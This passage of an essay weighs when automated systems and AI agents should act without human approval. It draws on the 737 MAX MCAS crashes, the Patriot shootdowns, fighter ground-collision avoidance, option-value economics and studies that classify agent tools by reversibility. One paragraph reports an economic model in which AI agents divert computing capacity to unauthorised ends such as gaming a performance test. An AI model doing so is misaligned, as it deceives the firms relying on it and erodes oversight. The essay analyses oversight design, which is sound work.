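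At first, a pilot could counter each command with a thumb switch that tilted the stabiliser back. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Suppose MCAS tilts the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot restores 2 degrees each time. After five rounds, the aircraft is as far out of balance as if the pilot had ignored one command. If the nose has dropped, the aircraft will also have picked up speed, so the air pushes harder on the tail and the pilot needs more force to correct the same tilt.

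The faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The nose-down tilt built up until it took more than 100 pounds of force on the control column to hold the aircraft level. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Neither pilot had been told about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the flight manual.

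The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser, adjusted it by hand and landed safely. Boeing reminded all airlines of this procedure after the crash. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also cut the power, but by then the stabiliser was already far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. They couldn't turn the hand wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on and made two brief corrections, but MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

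Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS started the emergency but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. The extra speed was a large part of why the hand wheel was so hard to move. Both points can be true, and together they are a strong argument against counting on a manual override, because the remedy that worked on one flight had stopped working on another within a few minutes of the first fault.

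Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down command and correct it within seconds. According to the US board, Boeing's simulator tests hadn't reproduced the other warnings that the same bad sensor would cause, including a control column that shook throughout the flight. US regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. To prevent the build-up, it acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and it can't tilt the stabiliser further than a pilot can overcome by pulling on the column.

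### The Patriot shootdowns

A mistaken missile launch is irreversible at the first step, because nobody can undo the strike after the missile hits. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified aircraft and missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards the base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that a fault, probably in the power supply, had also disabled the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The crew received no cockpit warning of the failure.

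The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They fired at what was actually a Tornado aircraft, killing both men on board. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

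Automation bias is too simple an explanation, because the crew queried the transponder, got no answer, and had very little other evidence to check. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture that headquarters had. They also hadn't received one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence.

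After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this check failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor launched at the false track homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

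Official accounts differ slightly on the mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. In either version, several people were involved and none stopped it. Commanders had added a real check, but the officer who used it either didn't know or didn't remember what his order would do.

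The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, points out that real targets were rare. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriot faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles and engaged all nine, almost certainly successfully. Its two mistaken shootdowns were an error rate of only about one in 20,000 missions, but they were also two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate system will raise a worrying share of its alarms over friendly aircraft.

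The board considered a largely automatic system suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley makes much the same argument from Patriot's history. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles that was designed to intercept them at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning friendly jets.

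After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one, but asking for permission may take longer than a missile takes to arrive. The head of Britain's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, which would have caught the Tornado's fault without slowing the Patriot crew. This was arguably the better fix, because it would have removed the misleading evidence before anyone had to decide in a minute whether to fire.

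The Army also began training crews on incidents like these and teaching them to question the system's classifications. But Hawley thought training was still too short, and that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, even with people at the controls.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes caused 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents these crashes by taking control of the aircraft. It compares the aircraft's position and motion with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings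 level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity without waiting for the pilot's approval, although the pilot can override it.

Waiting for the pilot's approval before pulling up can make a crash unavoidable. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. Pulling up at 5g, it needs roughly 210 metres to level out, plus whatever it loses while rolling upright. If the system had to wait two seconds for approval, it would need to request it at least 250 metres higher. An unconscious pilot wouldn't respond at any height.

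The US Air Force tried warnings, but these have to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so they also sound when a pilot is flying low on purpose and in full control. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) attributes the limited success of such systems to frequent nuisance warnings, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them, a form of approval fatigue. Auto GCAS can wait until almost the last moment because it doesn't need time for a person to respond. By then, an attentive pilot would usually have pulled up, so a continuing dive is good evidence that something is wrong.

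Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In one case, a student pilot blacked out during a training flight. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began a climb, and the student woke up and pulled harder on the stick.

In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. A company executive gave the same totals that month, but as minimums. Lockheed Martin's page lists the totals alongside plans for 2019 and 2020, so they may be out of date. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also adopting Auto GCAS.

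These figures come from the maker, and a count of saves leaves out anything that went wrong. Crash rates before and after installation would be better evidence. Still, a save is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, and even a few such cases would justify a system that rarely interferes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, but 12 saves can't confirm that figure.

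Its designers ranked three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists in order as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Collision prevention comes last even though it is the system's purpose. A system that pulls up at the wrong moment could injure the pilot or hit another aircraft in formation. The FAA VAIL Project explains that pilots turn off automatic systems that constantly get in their way, and those systems then protect nobody.

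"Do no harm" means that Auto GCAS must stay within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot. If it can't verify the sensor data on the aircraft's orientation, it temporarily switches itself off, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft towards the ground. The designers accept that it will fail to prevent some crashes as a result. Under "do not interfere", it must let pilots fly low, drop weapons and fly in close formation. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes how the designers used a version that pilots triggered themselves to find out when a rescue becomes a nuisance. Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied test pilots' trust in the system and found that it mattered to the pilots that the system avoided nuisance activations.

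### What makes acting without approval safe

Automatic action needs more justification than the danger of waiting, because the Patriot crew also believed that waiting might kill them. The consequences of a mistake matter too. An unnecessary pull-up usually means a few uncomfortable seconds for the pilot and perhaps a missed target, while an unnecessary missile launch kills people. When both waiting and acting can be fatal, the choice depends on how often the alarm is false. Patriot's false alarms were too frequent to justify automatic action with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

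MCAS is a harder comparison because it also moved an aircraft's controls for safety without the pilot's approval. But it relied on a single sensor, while Auto GCAS doesn't act when it can't verify its data. MCAS could also repeat its command for as long as the bad reading lasted, and the pilots had to counter it each time. An Auto GCAS pull-up ends once the aircraft is clear of the ground, and leaves it higher than before, which gives the pilot more time to deal with any problem.

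Like Auto GCAS, CME's five-second pause in 2010 took effect without human approval and replaced a dangerous situation with a safer one in which people had time to think. Knight needed a similar safeguard, a limit that cut off its own orders within a second. A rule that requires human approval for consequential actions should therefore exempt emergency stops.

The marketplace could let its software freeze all refunds whenever they reach ten times the normal rate, because a clerk can release them an hour later and most buyers will hardly notice. Freezing a seller's account on suspicion of fraud is less clear-cut because, as with the shop closed before Christmas, the freeze itself can harm the seller.

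## The economic case for reviewing irreversible actions

When software suspects a seller of fraud, the marketplace can freeze the account now or wait for more information. The right choice depends on the cost of a wrong freeze, the cost of waiting, and how much the marketplace would learn in the meantime. In 1974, economists worked out how to weigh these factors for decisions about land.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes an example from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), in which the authorities can either preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, planners don't yet know how much people will value the forest. Keeping it lets them cut it down later,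 but cutting it down is irreversible.

Keeping the forest therefore has an option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this gain equals the value of what planners learn by waiting, and that they benefit even if they are indifferent to risk. The usual mistake is to replace the uncertain future with its average and decide at once. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, did this.

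Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of being right, and that it gains 100 if right and loses 600 if wrong. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 on average, which is better than doing nothing. Now suppose that waiting costs 5 and reveals for certain whether the action is right. The decision-maker can then act only if it is right, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 on average. The option value, before subtracting the cost of waiting, is the expected loss avoided, 0.1 × 600 = 60.

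If someone can instead reverse a mistake at a total cost of 20, including any harm done in the meantime, acting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88. Waiting is still worth 85, so acting now is better, even though the action is just as likely to be wrong. With these odds, waiting is better only if a mistake costs more than 50.

The figure of 88 holds only if somebody notices every mistake in time. If 10% go unnoticed and each cost the full 600, the average mistake costs 78 and acting now is worth 82.2, so waiting is better again. Acting now is better only if people notice at least about 95% of mistakes.

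The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* stresses that waiting is also pointless if nobody learns anything from it. If the marketplace delays a deletion for a day but nobody opens the file, the value of the action falls from 30 to 25 with no benefit in return. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule for investments that can't be undone, which is to commit only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information.

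Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives whether or not the development goes ahead. The marketplace might have to close some accounts and see who appeals to learn whether a new fraud rule works. It would then do better to try the rule on a few accounts that it can easily reopen than to wait.

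### Review by people who miss things

A human review is a form of waiting, but it rarely reveals the truth for certain. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss that nobody can recover, *q* the catch rate and *c* the cost of a review. Reviewing the action prevents an average loss of *qpL*, so it pays when:

*qpL* > *c*

In the example, *p* is 0.1, *L* is 600 and *c* is 5, so *q* must exceed one twelfth, or about 8%. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action caught about 60% of the overreaching ones. At that rate, review would raise the value of the action from 30 to about 61, still well below the 88 it would be worth if someone could cheaply reverse it. Where the marketplace can make an action reversible, doing so may be worth more than adding a reviewer.

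The formula can be misleading because it compares review only with acting unreviewed, and not with declining to act. Suppose the loss is 1,200 and the reviewer catches just 5% of mistakes. Review prevents an average loss of 6 and costs 5, so it passes the test. But acting is worth −30 without review and −29 with it, so it is better not to act. The reviewer would have to catch more than 29% of mistakes before the action was worth taking. A weak approval step could do real damage if it led a company to automate something it should not have.

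Review can also delay good actions or block them. If *d* is the cost of the delay, *f* the share of right actions that reviewers refuse and *G* the gain from a right action, review pays when:

*qpL* > *c* + *d* + (1 − *p*)*fG*

With the original loss of 600, suppose the delay costs 2 and reviewers refuse 5% of right actions, each worth 100. The total cost of review rises from 5 to 11.5, and the catch rate required to break even rises from 8% to 19%. If reviewers refuse 20% of right actions, the required catch rate rises to 42%. For a deletion, the cost of a wrong refusal is usually small, because a clerk who refuses the deletion today can approve it next week.

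The cost of delay depends on how soon a reviewer is free. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that needs a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. The agent incurs separate costs for asking, for the answer and for each period of waiting. If a clerk has a one in four chance of being free each hour, the average wait is four hours. The agent's best strategy is to search first, ask after a certain number of failed searches, and keep searching while it waits if another search is worth its cost. In the marketplace, the software might fetch the courier's log before asking a clerk about a closure.

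### Reviewing eight actions instead of a thousand

The economic case for selective review is clearest when software takes many actions. Suppose the marketplace's software takes 1,000 actions, of which eight are irreversible, and 1% of each kind are wrong. A mistake costs 50,000 if the action is irreversible and 50 otherwise, and each review costs 2. These numbers are invented, although the share of irreversible actions matches Anthropic's estimate for actions taken through its public API.

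Without review, the expected loss is 4,000 from the irreversible actions (8 × 0.01 × 50,000) and 496 from the other 992. The irreversible actions are fewer than 1% of the total but account for 89% of the expected loss.

| Actions reviewed | Catch rate | Cost of reviews | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30% | 2,000 | 1,349 | −651 |
| Only the eight irreversible ones | 30% | 16 | 1,200 | 1,184 |
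| Only the eight irreversible ones | 80% | 16 | 3,200 | 3,184 |

Reviewing every action loses money because most reviews cost more than they could save. Even a perfect check of a reversible action would prevent an average loss of only 0.50, at a cost of 2. For an irreversible action, a reviewer who caught one mistake in 250 would cover the cost.

The difference between the first and last rows is 3,835, and it comes from two changes. Skipping 992 reviews saves 1,984 and adds 149 in losses, for a gain of 1,835 even if reviewers pay no closer attention. The other 2,000 depends on reviewers catching 80% of mistakes instead of 30% because they have fewer cases to look at.

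Nobody seems to have directly tested that second step, that people catch more wrong actions when a system asks them only about irreversible ones. Some indirect support comes from doctors, who accept fewer reminders when they receive more of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious, as they should be with a permanent deletion. But nearly all the oversight evidence it cites predates agents that work unaided for long periods.

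Other evidence suggests that attention is hard to improve. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check a computer-use agent's work. With a new interface for finding errors, participants were more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did no better.

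Selective review would still be better at Yan's rates. In the example, reviewing all 1,000 actions with a catch rate of 59.6% gains about 680, while reviewing only the eight irreversible ones with a catch rate of 53.9% gains 2,140. Selective review is better mainly because the losses are so unequal, so it could remain better even if reviewers became somewhat less attentive. Attention matters more for how much harm remains, since reviewers with a catch rate of 30% still let through an average of 2,800 in irreversible losses.

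A company might abandon this kind of review because it would seldom see one catch an error. On these numbers, the software proposes one wrong irreversible action in every 12,500 actions. Over those 12,500 actions, the marketplace pays 200 for 100 reviews, and 99 of them are of correct actions. A manager who judged the reviews by a typical month's results could easily decide that they were a waste of money.

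### Other ways to divide decisions between people and AI

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) starts from an error limit. Experts evaluate a sample of the AI's answers, and the organisation uses the results to automate as many answers as it can within the limit. The experts handle the rest. This method suits work in which all errors cost about the same. In the marketplace, an error limit of 1% would let the software take all 1,000 actions unreviewed, including the eight that account for most of the loss. The marketplace would need a separate, much stricter limit for deletions.

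*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. If errors don't spread, it is best to review every action when the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. But a later action may build on an earlier mistake. For example, software may close an account because it previously recorded the wrong delivery address. Each unreviewed action then becomes more dangerous as more actions go unreviewed, so reviewing some of them can be worthwhile even if each error does little harm by itself.

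Suppose the harm per action is 0.3 times the cost of a review, and unreviewed errors spread at the rate that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses in its example. The cheapest policy is then to review 22% of actions. This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only 30% of errors, the cheapest policy would be to review nothing, because each review would prevent too little harm to cover its cost.

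People can also make an automated decision worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence even though it partly repeats what they already know. Once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than with this person's help. If the two have mostly the same information, the AI does better alone as soon as it is more capable than the person. A clerk who sees only the software's summary before approving a deletion can add little. The clerk is more useful with evidence the software didn't have, such as information from a phone call with the member.

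*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes that people and AI are perfect substitutes within a task. The AI brings the work up to a certain accuracy, and the time a person needs depends on how far that falls short of the required accuracy. This may be reasonable for data entry, but it seems less suited to review, because the errors the AI leaves may be the hardest for a person to find.

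### When waiting is also irreversible

Doing nothing is often unsafe, though all these calculations treat it as safe. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Waiting for better evidence allows greenhouse gases to build up for centuries, but acting early commits money that nobody can get back, and a switch to nuclear power could bring irreversible harms of its own. He describes such choices as involving "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and thinks the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

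The marketplace faces this problem when its software suspects that a thief is about to withdraw a seller's balance. If the software waits for a clerk to review the withdrawal, the money may be gone for good. If it wrongly blocks the withdrawal, an honest seller might be unable to pay staff that day. Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets is a more extreme case, since waiting for the pilot's approval can cause the crash.

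Option value still matters despite this objection, but the cost of waiting has to include whatever the wait could permanently destroy. In the earlier example, the action gains 100 or loses 600. If the opportunity may disappear during the wait, waiting is still better than acting now unless the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds 61%. If the action could lose only 100, acting now would be worth 80, and waiting would be worse if that chance exceeded about 6%.

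Holding the withdrawal for an hour protects the money and causes an honest seller fairly little inconvenience, so a short hold with a clerk on duty is probably better than paying at once or blocking the account indefinitely. A rule to do nothing when in doubt would let the thief get away.

Sunstein also questions the concept of irreversibility. Every choice is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. On one view, irreversibility matters only because it makes a serious harm worse. The formula is consistent with that view, because a trivial loss has a tiny *L* even if it is permanent.

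On another view, some losses are irreversible because what people lose is unique and money can't replace it. Sunstein's examples include an endangered species. A member's last messages from a friend who has died might also qualify. Nobody can put a convincing figure on losing them, but the marketplace only needs to judge whether the loss is large enough to justify review. With a 1% error rate, a 30% catch rate and a review cost of 2, review is worthwhile if a mistake is worse than losing about 667. Most people could judge whether losing the messages is worse than that.

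### Limits of the irreversibility effect

Henry's result, known as the irreversibility effect, is that someone who expects to learn more before making later choices should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for the effect in people's experimental choices, but it has exceptions as a claim about what people should do.

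Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that the effect always holds when the irreversible choice is all or nothing. Someone who has already committed can't use new information, so better information raises only the value of keeping the choice open.

The effect can fail when people choose how much to commit. Epstein considers someone who divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and who will learn more about the return on savings later. The prospect of learning more is a reason to save more, because money already spent can't be invested using the new information. It is also a reason to spend more today, because better investments let the person worry less about the future. In Epstein's model, the result depends on how averse to risk the person is. People with a value below 1 on the standard measure of risk aversion save more, those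 above 1 save less, and those at exactly 1 don't change their plans.

This also applies to companies that care only about profit. Epstein models a firm that maximises expected profit and must order equipment before hiring workers. If the firm expects to learn more about prices before hiring, it could order either more equipment or less, depending on its technology. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but agrees that it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

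Epstein's exceptions don't matter for a single deletion, because the software either deletes the records or keeps them. They could matter if the marketplace were deciding how many old accounts to purge or how much of its cash to commit. Even in the all-or-nothing case, the effect is only that better information makes committing now less attractive than before, which doesn't mean waiting is always worthwhile.

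Option value matters much more in some cases than in others. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value respondents placed on being able to learn more before committing was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

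### When nobody knows the probabilities

The marketplace is unlikely to know how often its software wrongly deletes records, especially if this has never happened, but it may not need a precise figure. In the example with 1,000 actions and a 30% catch rate, reviewing an irreversible action pays if more than about one in 7,500 is wrong. Reviewing a reversible action pays only if more than about one in 7.5 is wrong. At any error rate between those two, the best policy is to review only the eight irreversible actions.

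That margin is comfortable because an irreversible mistake costs a thousand times as much as a reversible one. Suppose a mistaken bulk refund costs 5,000 because the marketplace recovers only part of the money. Review then pays for itself if more than one in 750 bulk refunds is wrong. The marketplace might plausibly estimate its error rate at one in 500 or one in 2,000, and review would be worthwhile only at the first rate. For such actions, it would be worth having people check a sample to measure the error rate before settling on a rule.

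The OECD similarly argues that in climate policy, where the probabilities are largely unknown, waiting can still help if it reveals something about them. If clerks review every deletion for a few months and record each one they stop, the marketplace prevents some losses and gets a rough minimum for the software's error rate.

The calculation also treats errors in the eight irreversible actions as independent, but one faulty update could make all eight wrong at once. A loss of 400,000 in a single day might bankrupt a company that could have survived eight separate losses of 50,000 over several years. A company that can't survive the worst case should therefore review more than the formula indicates, or limit the total amount at risk.

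### Who bears the loss

The formula gives a different result when a company pays for only part of the damage. Suppose a wrongly deleted sales history costs 50,000, of which the seller bears 90% and the marketplace 10%. The marketplace still gains from a basic review of each deletion, because the review costs 2 and prevents an average loss to the marketplace of 15.

The marketplace has much less reason to make the review a good one. Suppose a slower review costs 52 per deletion and catches 80% of mistakes instead of 30%. For the eight deletions, it costs an extra 400 and prevents an extra 2,000 in losses, so it is worthwhile overall. But only 200 of that saving goes to the marketplace, which would therefore lose money by improving the review. A company acting in its own interest could keep a human check but spend far too little on it.

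Robodebt was worse than this example because most of the harm fell on people who received false debts. Until the courts intervened, a false debt that nobody contested looked like a saving in the government's accounts, so the department had a financial reason to avoid finding its own mistakes.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this problem to grow as AI improves. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human experts and on how long mistakes take to show. A programmer can learn of some errors in milliseconds, but an investor may need years to learn whether an investment was a mistake. When automation is cheap and verification is expensive, companies have an incentive to use the software unchecked, because they keep the gains while others share the risk.

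This is a theoretical model, and it predicts an ever wider gap only if human checking remains the bottleneck. The example with 1,000 actions gives some reason to be less pessimistic about irreversible ones. At a 30% catch rate, the marketplace could spend up to 150 on each of those eight reviews, 75 times the assumed cost, and still prevent more loss than it spent. But this reasoning fails if the reviewer would need a year to learn whether the action was right.

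Some losses spread well beyond a company's customers. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to something unauthorised, such as gaming a performance test. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. Each firm accounts for its own exposure to that loss but ignores how its agents raise the risk for everyone else.

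Pinter finds that more verification doesn't always help. If all firms improve verification at once, more AI capacity goes to useful work, firms compete harder for workers, and wages rise. That makes useful AI work less profitable and partly cancels the improvement. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off. The result depends on the model's assumptions about wages and on what the agents value, so it is more useful as a warning against assuming that firms should always verify more than as a guide to how much verification to buy.

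Workers and their employers can also have different incentives to check an AI's work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. As in the review formula, the benefit of checking depends on the AI's error rate, the worker's chance of catching an error and what the worker gains by fixing it. In their main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker but 26 to the institution, so the worker stops checking sooner than the institution would like.

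In this model, a small difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check the AI's output and the other to accept it without looking, even if neither trusts the AI too much. Some of what looks like automation bias could therefore be a sensible response to how an employer rewards people. If the marketplace pays clerks by the number of cases they close, a clerk who spends ten minutes reviewing a deletion loses money, while the seller bears most of the loss from a careless approval.

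## What it takes to undo an action

The economic case for reviewing only irreversible actions assumes that someone can identify them. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the party that acted must already be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose a marketplace's software mistakenly cuts the price of a seller's lamp from $90 to $9. The software can restore the old price because the change log shows it and the software has permission to set prices. If nobody has visited the page in the meantime, this fully undoes the mistake. If a buyer has already ordered the lamp for $9, restoring the price isn't enough, and the marketplace must either disappoint the buyer or pay the seller the difference. A less obvious problem arises if the log records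 that the price changed but not what it was before, because the software then doesn't have the old price to restore.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi's classes run from R0 to R4. Applied to the marketplace, they look roughly like this:

| Class | What recovery takes | Marketplace example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing a private note after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
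| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Refunding $80 that the marketplace can charge again | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a seller's account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing a fraud warning to a seller's customers | Never act alone |

R3 includes any change to someone's access, however easy it is to reverse, so it covers closing an account even though a clerk can reopen it in a minute. Under this scheme the software would have needed approval before closing the seller's shop ahead of Christmas. The reason has more to do with severity than with reversibility, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines the two.

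An action belongs to the class of its worst effect, and any tool the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4. The same tool can fall into different classes depending on the request. For example, a file editor has no effect when it only previews a change, but it does when it saves the change. The wording of a request can be misleading, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can call a function that changes data.

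Automatic notifications are hard to classify. If the software's action is to email a customer, that action is R4. If the software changes a price and the website then alerts 500 people who are watching the item, the class depends only on whether the price can be changed back. Waghmare and Sufi concede that a reviewer could reasonably choose a higher class.

*Revisable by Design* has a simpler scheme based on the state of the world. Its "idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can delete. Compensable actions include booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee, and irreversible ones include deleting the only copy of some data. "Idempotent" is a slightly confusing label because it normally describes an action that has no further effect when repeated. Closing an account is idempotent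 in that sense, but the first closure still changes something.

*Revisable by Design* classifies an action by whether an inverse exists, while Waghmare and Sufi also consider who can carry out the inverse and who has seen the change. If only an engineer can restore a deleted record, the deletion could count as reversible in *Revisable by Design* but would be R3 for Waghmare and Sufi. Sending an email is compensable in *Revisable by Design*, because the agent can send a correction, but irreversible for Waghmare and Sufi. Either classification can be right, depending on what the email said. A correction fixes a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help much if the email revealed a member's home address to a stranger.

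*Revisable by Design* also distinguishes an agent's working memory from what it has done to the world. Developers can cut the memory back to any earlier point, but they can't unsend an email. A better model therefore can't remove the difficulty of undoing a bad action once the agent has taken it, but better tools can, for example by letting the agent cancel a booking or by leaving payment until last. Human approval doesn't remove the difficulty either because, as Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and not on who authorised it.

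### Labelling 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. With AI assistance, they put 333 tools in R0, 115 (21.5%) in R4, and the other 88 in the three classes in between. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything were in R4.

MCP lets developers attach hints to their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data, can destroy it or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes and compared the results with their own classification for the 481 tools where this was possible. The two differed for 118 tools. These included all 13 compensable tools, because the hints cannot express compensation.

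In 61 cases the difference would change whether the software asks for approval. If it followed the hints, it would ask about 41 tools that are listed as safe in the registry, and would run 20 without asking that are listed as needing approval. Developers had marked ten of those 20 as read-only, while Waghmare and Sufi had called them irreversible. Nobody has established which label is correct in each case, but a company that relied on either set of labels alone would be taking a risk.

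Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving AI-suggested ratings in batches, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Most of the disagreements were over tools in the registry's three middle classes, where only 17 of 80 ratings matched, compared with 58 of 68 for tools in R0 or R4.

The disagreement was worst for the tools that matter most to a threshold. Of the 31 tools that the registry listed as restorable, Sufi confirmed one. A company following the registry would let its software use all 31 without asking, but under Sufi's ratings it would allow only one. Sufi's ratings and the registry's differed over whether outsiders might have noticed a change, who would have to do the recovery, and whether to count possible failures.

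The overall match rate of 51% may make the registry look worse than it is, because the sample deliberately included every tool from the two smallest classes. If Sufi's ratings followed the same pattern across all 536 tools, about 74% would match. But independent reviewers could easily disagree with the registry more often than Sufi did, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and saw the AI's suggestions first. Some of those suggestions were wrong; for example, the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect, even though the tool has an option to save the results to a file.

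### Tools and calls

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, while Waghmare and Sufi put 21.5% of tools in R4. These figures can both be accurate because Anthropic counted calls, meaning each time an agent used a tool, and Waghmare and Sufi counted the tools themselves. Suppose the marketplace's software has five tools, and one of them (20%) permanently deletes records. If eight of every 1,000 calls are deletions, only 0.8% of the calls are irreversible.

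The two figures also cover different software. Anthropic sampled 998,481 calls from its own customers, nearly half of them for software engineering. An agent that edits the same file 50 times contributes 50 calls, so repetitive, mostly harmless work counts heavily. Claude labelled the calls but couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

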